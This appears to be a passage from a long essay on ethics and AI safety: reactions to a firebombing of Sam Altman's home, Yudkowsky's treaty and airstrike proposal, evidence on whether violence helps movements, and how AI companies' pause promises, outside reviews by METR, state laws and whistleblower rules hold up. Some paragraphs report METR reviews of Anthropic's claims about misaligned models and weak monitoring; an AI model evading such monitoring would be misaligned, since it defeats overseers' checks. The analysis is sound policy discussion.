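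Reactions to the firebombing support the same conclusion. People who knew a lot about AI quickly condemned it, while many outsiders seemed thrilled, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Instagram users, some posting under their full names, asked where they could contribute to a bail fund. Many people had responded similarly in December 2024 after a gunman killed the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. Evidently people can approve of attacking an executive without believing that his company threatens humanity. But comments on social media don't show how common this approval is, and people who work in AI safety would have risked their careers by cheering.

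### Who is to blame?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety, thinks the AI safety movement's leaders share responsibility for the violence. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant warnings of imminent extinction from prominent people such as Yudkowsky push someone into "extreme action". She thinks anxious young followers looking for a purpose can become radicals even if nobody tells them to be violent. She also pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time humanity may have, though she acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. She said the lockdown at OpenAI had been a warning.

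Krueger calls this a double standard. The environmental movement is much larger and has warned of catastrophe for decades, and its few violent members have mostly attacked property. When gunmen killed a Democratic legislator in Minnesota and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, most people blamed the killers, not everyone who shared the killers' politics. Krueger suspects that movements usually turn violent after someone uses violence against them, and seldom because of their beliefs alone.

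He gives too little attention to one exception he mentions, the people who bombed abortion clinics. They said they were preventing murder, and someone who attacked an AI company might say much the same. Anti-abortion extremists have killed at least 11 people in the United States since 1993. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills innocent human beings, and almost all of them have remained peaceful. But when that many people hold a belief, a series of murders can happen even if very few of them turn violent, and talk of AI extinction now reaches audiences of a similar size.

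Yudkowsky is partly replying to an argument he thinks critics are making, that the warning that superintelligence could kill everyone must be false because someone might use it to justify violence. He is right that this would be a terrible argument, but Weiss-Blatt's complaint doesn't depend on it, because a true warning can also drive somebody to violence.

His other reply is more persuasive. He argued that leaders should ask their followers to behave peacefully, and that they do, but that with so many listeners and ordinary rates of mental illness, they cannot succeed every time. If a society silenced every warning that might set off one disturbed person, it could not discuss nuclear war or climate change either. He also accused some supporters of faster AI development of taunting people who fear extinction for not being violent. He took this as a sign that those supporters expected violence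 to help their own side, but added that other supporters had objected to the taunts.

Psychosis makes it harder to determine what caused the violence. People who become delusional often build their delusions from whatever frightens those around them, which at other times has been the devil or the secret police. Warnings about AI could therefore have given Moreno-Gama a target without causing his illness. That would clear the movement of the most serious charge against it, but it would not lessen the danger to Altman.

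How advocates talk about individuals may affect the risk of violence more than how bad they say the danger is. A reader of Nate Soares's essay on courage wanted activists to call the people who run AI companies evil and to shun them. An unstable person who believed that would have particular people to hate. If he instead believed Yudkowsky's description of an industry in which any executive would quickly be replaced, he would have less reason to attack one. No study has compared the two messages, but advocates lose little by choosing the second, which is safer.

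PauseAI goes further and argues that movements like its own prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, made the same argument to Goldman, saying that nonviolent organising gives people something else to do. Both have an interest in believing this. It may well be true of most members, but Moreno-Gama had contact with both groups and allegedly attacked Altman anyway. When Stop AI told him that talk of violence would get him banned, he stopped posting on its forum. The warning upheld the forum's rule but also ended any influence the group might have had over him.

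### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Critics who hold Yudkowsky responsible often cite his March 2023 article in TIME. In it, he called for an international agreement to halt large AI training runs and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt. These critics argue that he has no right to be shocked by a firebomb after recommending bombing.

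In an essay he published after the attack on Altman, Yudkowsky answered that ordinary people understand the difference between law and individual violence. When a state works well, its force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a few sources, such as the city and the national government, whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays her taxes knows that the police will not come for her over taxes, but following the rules does not protect her from a stranger who has privately decided that she deserves to die.

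He wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips used to build advanced AI in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. Countries would say in advance what would happen to anyone who broke the ban, so that ideally nobody would need to use force. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, for example, the United States and China would first tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed.

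Yudkowsky complained that opponents had invented a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters", but an earlier remark of his made the invention easier to believe. Speaking off the cuff before the TIME article, he tried to picture a world that had survived and described a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce the ban. He later wrote that he did not endorse this as a policy, adding, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example". He now says there would be no reason to use a nuclear weapon on a data centre and that he is proud humanity has kept its taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

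The distinction is sound, but it has limits. Most people who support a law against burglary accept that police may use force to enforce it, and nobody accuses them of encouraging vigilantes. But readers of his essay pointed out that a government's force is not always lawful or predictable, for instance when prosecutors enforce a law against some people and ignore others. Force used against a government is not always chaotic either. One reader gave the example of the English Parliament, which took up arms against Charles I and claimed to be defending laws that the king had broken.

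A strike on a country that never signed the treaty is the hardest case for Yudkowsky. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and a data centre that may one day produce a dangerous system is not an armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, arguing that it could not wait for Iraq to build a weapon. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Some historians think it led Iraq to put more effort into a secret weapons programme. A strike on a data centre might also kill innocent technicians, and if the data centre were in North Korea, the country could retaliate with its roughly 50 nuclear weapons.

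These reasons to doubt the policy do not show that Yudkowsky relaxed his own ethical rules. He proposed it openly, for governments to debate, and he had never claimed to be a pacifist. Many people who don't particularly fear AI support military action to stop nuclear proliferation.

### Does violence fail?

Yudkowsky's essay also gives a practical argument against attacking people or companies:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to cover the whole world.
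2. No single executive, researcher or company is essential. If one company closed, others would buy its chips and hire its staff.
3. An individual attack therefore cannot stop superintelligence, while a law enforced in every country could.

He compares someone who turns to violence to a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer. However desperate the parent is, killing puppies does not cure cancer. One reader objected that this would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman does influence how quickly companies build AI. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten executives into slowing down. Intimidation does sometimes work, so the argument that violence doesn't work also needs evidence about how the public and governments respond to attacks.

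Members of Stop AI liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Their main explanation is that peaceful campaigns attract many more people, including some the government depends on, such as soldiers and civil servants.

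The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works if people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance. Krueger raises a different doubt, that AI campaigners want a particular policy and are not trying to bring down a government. Even a successful national campaign would leave companies in other countries free to continue. The book also compares mass campaigns, so it does not cover an attack by one man with a bottle of petrol.

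Experiments measure public sympathy more directly. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled studies in which people read news articles about real or invented protests and then rated their support for the protesters' cause. Reading about a nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations on average. With an effect of that size, about 60 per cent of those readers would support the cause more than the median person who read nothing about a protest. Reading about a violent protest had an average effect of −0.04, which was not statistically significant. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.19 and 0.12.

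These results support peaceful protest more clearly than they support the common claim that violence backfires. They are consistent with violence losing a cause some sympathy, making no difference or even helping slightly. Participants gave their opinions soon after reading an article, and the studies could not measure whether violence frightened a company into changing its plans or led a government to crack down. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. Readers would probably react differently to a riot than to an attempt to kill a man in his home.

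Evidence from real elections suggests that violence does greater harm to a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and concluded in 2020 that violent ones had moved between about 1.5 and 8 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election. Peaceful protests, especially when police attacked the marchers, had won sympathy for civil rights. Wasow used rainfall to help test whether the violence caused the shift, since people riot less when it rains. But that was one country in an extraordinary year, and civil rights already divided the main parties in a way that AI safety does not yet.

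Krueger expects violence to harm the movement by discrediting it and giving governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It might also lead governments to treat AI as a national security issue, with less public oversight and less cooperation between countries. There are small signs of the first two effects. Commentators used the firebombing against PauseAI within days, and the U.S. Attorney in San Francisco said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy. An AI safety group that wants a treaty with China has more to lose from a security crackdown than most protest movements do.

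### Useless or wrong?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay were uneasy that he spent so much of it arguing that violence would not work, and wondered whether he would support terrorism if it did. He replied that he had not said he would, and pointed to his 2008 essay on why people should distrust their own reasons for breaking moral rules. Others in AI safety said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil for the same reasons murder usually is, but that this argument was unlikely to dissuade somebody already considering it.

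That explains why the practical argument gets so much space. A person who has decided that humanity's survival outweighs everything already knows he is breaking a rule, so pointing it out will not sway him. He may listen if someone shows him that the attack would leave the danger unchanged and make a treaty less likely. The research on moral conviction gives this approach some support, since people who are certain that a goal is right care less about whether the means are proper.

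The practical argument is weak as a promise to other people, though. If a campaigner told an executive, "I won't hurt you, because your company would replace you within a week," the executive would wonder what happens if he becomes harder to replace. Yudkowsky's second step is a claim about the AI industry in 2026, and it could become false if, for example, one small team got far ahead of everyone else and kept its methods secret. A person who rejected violence only because no one is essential would then have to reconsider.

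The argument is also incomplete. One reader noticed that Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if individual violence achieves nothing, when the defensible claim is that it does worse than peaceful methods. Even a small chance of delaying superintelligence by a few days would be worth a great deal to somebody who multiplies it by 8 billion lives. Refuting that person on their own terms requires showing that the backlash would do more harm than the delay would do good. The experiments on protest are nowhere near precise enough to show that, though the objection that murder is wrong doesn't depend on such an estimate.

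People in the movement gave both reasons in April. Krueger wrote mostly about why violence would not stop AI. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. He said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). PauseAI said that it exists because everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family, and that violence against anyone contradicts everything it stands for. Yudkowsky ended his essay by hoping that everyone, "Sam Altman too", would survive.

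These statements cannot prove what the group's members privately think, because a group has good reason to condemn an attack in moral terms even if it is insincere. Their conduct before the attacks is better evidence. Hall refused to hand over the group's money and was allegedly punched for it. His colleagues then warned the companies they had been trying to shut down, although the warning was bound to produce humiliating headlines about Stop AI. Activists who objected to violence only because it was bad for the cause would have been tempted to keep quiet and hope that Kirchner calmed down.

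## What makes ethical limits hold when people believe everything is at stake?

Sam Kirchner could give up nonviolence himself, but he couldn't give it up on behalf of Stop AI, because his colleagues still accepted the rule. An AI company's promise to pause is usually weaker, because the people who made it can also rewrite it.

### How a promise gives way

A promise of this kind tends to fail in four steps:

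1. A company promises to stop training if it cannot show that its next model is safe.
2. A rival pulls ahead.
3. The company's leaders estimate again what stopping would cost the world. They get a larger number, because a less careful company would now set the pace.
4. They revise the promise.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leaders think breaking the promise would do as much harm, through lost trust, as 10 million deaths. When they make the promise, they are well ahead and think a pause would raise the risk of extinction by only 0.05 percentage points. That is 4 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, so they would keep the promise. After the rival's advance, they put the increase at 0.5 points, or 40 million expected deaths, so revising the promise seems to them like a duty.

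The break-even point is 0.125 percentage points, and nobody can measure extinction risk that precisely. The leaders are relying on a number they cannot check, and their shares are worth more if that number is high.

A promise to pause is especially hard to keep because the arrival of dangerously capable AI, which is supposed to trigger the pause, also makes pausing look like a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, roughly following this pattern.

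Heavier penalties would do little to deter a sincere believer. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so 40 million lives are worth over $400 trillion, far more than any fine. Penalties should work better on a company that uses the stakes as a pretext, because its main concern is money.

Giving someone else control of the promise helps more. The gambler who phones his wife to say that his limit was too rigid could have signed up to GAMSTOP, a British scheme that blocks people from licensed gambling websites. He would choose a period of at least six months and could not cancel it early, however good his reasons seemed.

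### Rules without exceptions

An absolute rule avoids the estimate altogether. A person who will not lie in any emergency doesn't have to decide whether this is one.

Governments have agreed, in the UN Convention against Torture, that no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. But after the attacks of September 2001, the United States, which had ratified the convention, got around the ban without claiming an exception. In a 2002 memo, Justice Department lawyers wrote that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. CIA interrogators then waterboarded prisoners. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, soon after it leaked.

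Whoever interprets an absolute rule can waive it in practice, but this is harder when a breach is easy to recognise. Stop AI's ban on violence is fairly robust because it is hard to argue that a punch isn't violence. A rule against building dangerous AI is much easier to evade, because the company building the AI usually decides what counts as dangerous.

### Would it survive being known?

Kant argued in 1795 that an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would succeed only while its principle stayed secret. Christiano's test is similar but consequentialist: a person imagines that everyone knows what sort of person would choose the act. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a more demanding test in her 1978 book *Lying*. She argued that a liar should consider whether reasonable people, including those being deceived, would accept the excuse, and that it is better to ask some of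 them than to imagine their answers.

The person applying a publicity test can waive it without anyone noticing, and can do so sincerely. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Someone who agrees with him will not feel bound to explain his actions publicly.

The test is good at detecting concealment. OpenAI's exit agreements plainly fail it, because departing staff could not even mention them. But the test is no use when a company openly drops a promise, as Anthropic did in February when it announced the decision and gave its reasons.

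Some secrets are legitimate, and Bok's account of them applies well to AI companies. Police need not reveal which cars are unmarked, but the public can know that they use unmarked cars and can object to the practice. A company could likewise announce that it withholds details of how criminals might get around its safeguards, but it would find it harder to announce that it withholds evidence that the safeguards are poor.

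### What an outside reviewer can do

An outside reviewer can disagree with a company in public. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as negative.

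In October, METR reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misaligned models (those that pursue goals nobody intended) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's report, and called their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR clarified and reworded some points after hearing from the company, but kept its conclusions.

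Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

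This is reassuring about July 2026 but not about later models, since the risk may have been low mainly because the models were weak. The reviewers' job was also relatively easy, because they could criticise the evidence and still agree that nothing needed to stop. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded, a week before a major launch, that the risk was high.

Anthropic has since given METR much better access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

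In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. So Anthropic sets the threshold, can change it, and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed it, while METR can only tell the public that the judgement may be wrong.

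An outside reviewer cannot always tell the public the reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that fears a race would redact such information, but so would any company with trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which motive applied. METR did at least have the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

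Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client's employees might have to withdraw from the client's audit.

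Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. This standard rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does not cover friendship or evaluators' knowledge that a hostile review could be their last. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Such support might make it harder to withdraw evaluators' access.

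Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where government examiners work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks and were still too slow to use them. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

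### What three states require

Law is the hardest of these limits for a company to waive, because the company cannot dismiss the attorney general who enforces it. Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
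| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law is deliberately modest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its successor as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, according to the law firm Steptoe, and Illinois has since revived the audit requirement.

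SB 53 does bind a company to its own published promises, up to a point. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (California Legislature). If it fails to follow that framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York's final text follows California's closely and appears to work the same way, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois audits could expose a breach that a company had not reported.

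But a company may rewrite its framework. In California it must publish any significant change, and the justification for it, within 30 days. A company can therefore legally make a promise and then revise it when a rival advances, though it has to explain why.

These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has two documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and the weaker "compliance framework" that Nathan Calvin criticised in the list Mowshowitz reproduced. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to do the same, since the state can punish it for breaking the promises in its legal framework. The more ambitious promises then go into a document the company can abandon without legal penalty.

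The penalties are small, too. A $1 million fine is about 0.003% of what Anthropic raised from investors in February. Legislatures can also repeal these laws, and Congress can override them, as Anthropic's draft bill would partly have done.

### Employees who speak up

None of this works if nobody outside a company learns what it has done. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

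SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks may tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign away the right to do so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

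The protection covers reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but not a post that 100 million people read. It also leaves out many engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with risk.

Even so, it changes what a company can expect to hide. If 50 people know that a safety test was rigged, and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because one mistaken employee can do damage by publishing a dangerous secret. Reporting confidentially to a regulator reduces that danger, because the regulator can examine the claim before it spreads.

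### The case against rigid limits

Anything that makes a rule harder to break also makes it harder to break when someone should. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early warning centre, saw five American missiles approaching on his screens. His job was to pass the warning up the chain. Instead he told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not be sure. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. If he had passed the warning on as required, he might have helped to start a nuclear war.

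Petrov's case supports a narrower exception than it seems to, because he broke procedure to hold back from something irreversible. If he had been wrong, Soviet commanders would have lost some minutes of warning, which is serious, but his decision would not have launched anything. A company that abandons a pause breaks its rule to go ahead with something that may be irreversible.

People who keep strict rules may also lose influence to people who don't. Over time, the leading AI companies would all be ones that never had scruples or had dropped them.

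The history of biological weapons gives this worry some support. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States kept to that decision. In 1972 its main rival, the Soviet Union, signed the treaty banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history and violated the treaty for nearly 20 years.

Yet they lost little by this restraint. Germs are poor weapons for a country that already has nuclear missiles, and they also endanger its own people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant and killed at least 66 people in the surrounding city. Restraint would mean giving up far more if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage. But an uncontrollable superintelligence would give its owner nothing, so a company that fears losing control has less reason to envy a rival that builds it first than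 a company that fears only losing the market does.

A fixed commitment also gives its maker benefits that a flexible one doesn't. Staff and donors can base decisions on it, and rivals can negotiate over it. Two companies may each be willing to stop if the other does, but they can't reach an agreement if both are known to reconsider their promises whenever the race gets closer.

A conditional promise avoids some of the trouble. Several American states have agreed to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors have joined, so a state can sign today without putting itself at a disadvantage. AI companies could likewise bind themselves to pause as soon as, say, four named rivals had accepted the same terms and inspectors. Each company could wait for the others to sign first, but one that says it cannot stop alone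 would find it awkward to refuse.

### Who decides on an exception?

In most American states, a criminal defendant who says he broke the law to prevent something worse can plead necessity. He usually has to show that the harm was imminent, that no lawful alternative would have worked, and that he caused less harm than he prevented. His belief has to be reasonable as well as sincere, and a judge or jury decides whether it was.

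Those conditions apply fairly well to AI. A company that wanted to train past its own limit could be asked for evidence that a particular rival was about to build something dangerous, that its own next model would help prevent this, and that it had already appealed to governments and to the rival. "We would fall behind" meets none of these conditions, but an intelligence report that another developer had lost control of a system the company's next model could help contain might meet all three.

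Having somebody else weigh the evidence matters at least as much. In the invented example with 100,000 temptations to break a rule, people felt justified on 2,088 occasions and were right on 90 of them. If they also needed approval from a reviewer who accepts 90 per cent of the good cases and 5 per cent of the bad ones, about 81 justified breaches and 100 unjustified ones would go ahead. The share of breaches that are justified would rise from 4 per cent to about 45 per cent. If a second reviewer of the same quality also had to agree, it would rise to about 94 per cent.

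Most of that improvement disappears if the reviewer thinks like the applicant. If a friend from the same research centre accepts half of the bad cases, nearly 1,000 of them get through, and under 8 per cent of the cases that get through are right. Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties therefore concerns how well the review works as well as how it looks.

When there is no time to ask first, an older solution is to keep the rule and judge the person who broke it afterwards. In 1884 two shipwrecked English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy who was already close to death. The judges refused to make an exception for necessity and sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. This kept the rule in place without hanging the men for what many people thought they would have done themselves. Walzer took a similar view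 of leaders in a supreme emergency.

An executive who broke a safety limit in a real emergency could report it the same day, resign, and let a public inquiry decide whether to excuse him. Someone who only wanted to stay ahead of competitors would probably find those terms unattractive. But a person's willingness to suffer for a decision is only evidence that he is sincere, and he may still be wrong.

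A government is the natural body to approve exceptions to limits that protect the public from a company, since voters can remove it, but it is the wrong one when the limits protect people from the government itself. When the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, a clause letting officials waive Anthropic's rules in an emergency would have let the customer decide whether the rules applied to it.
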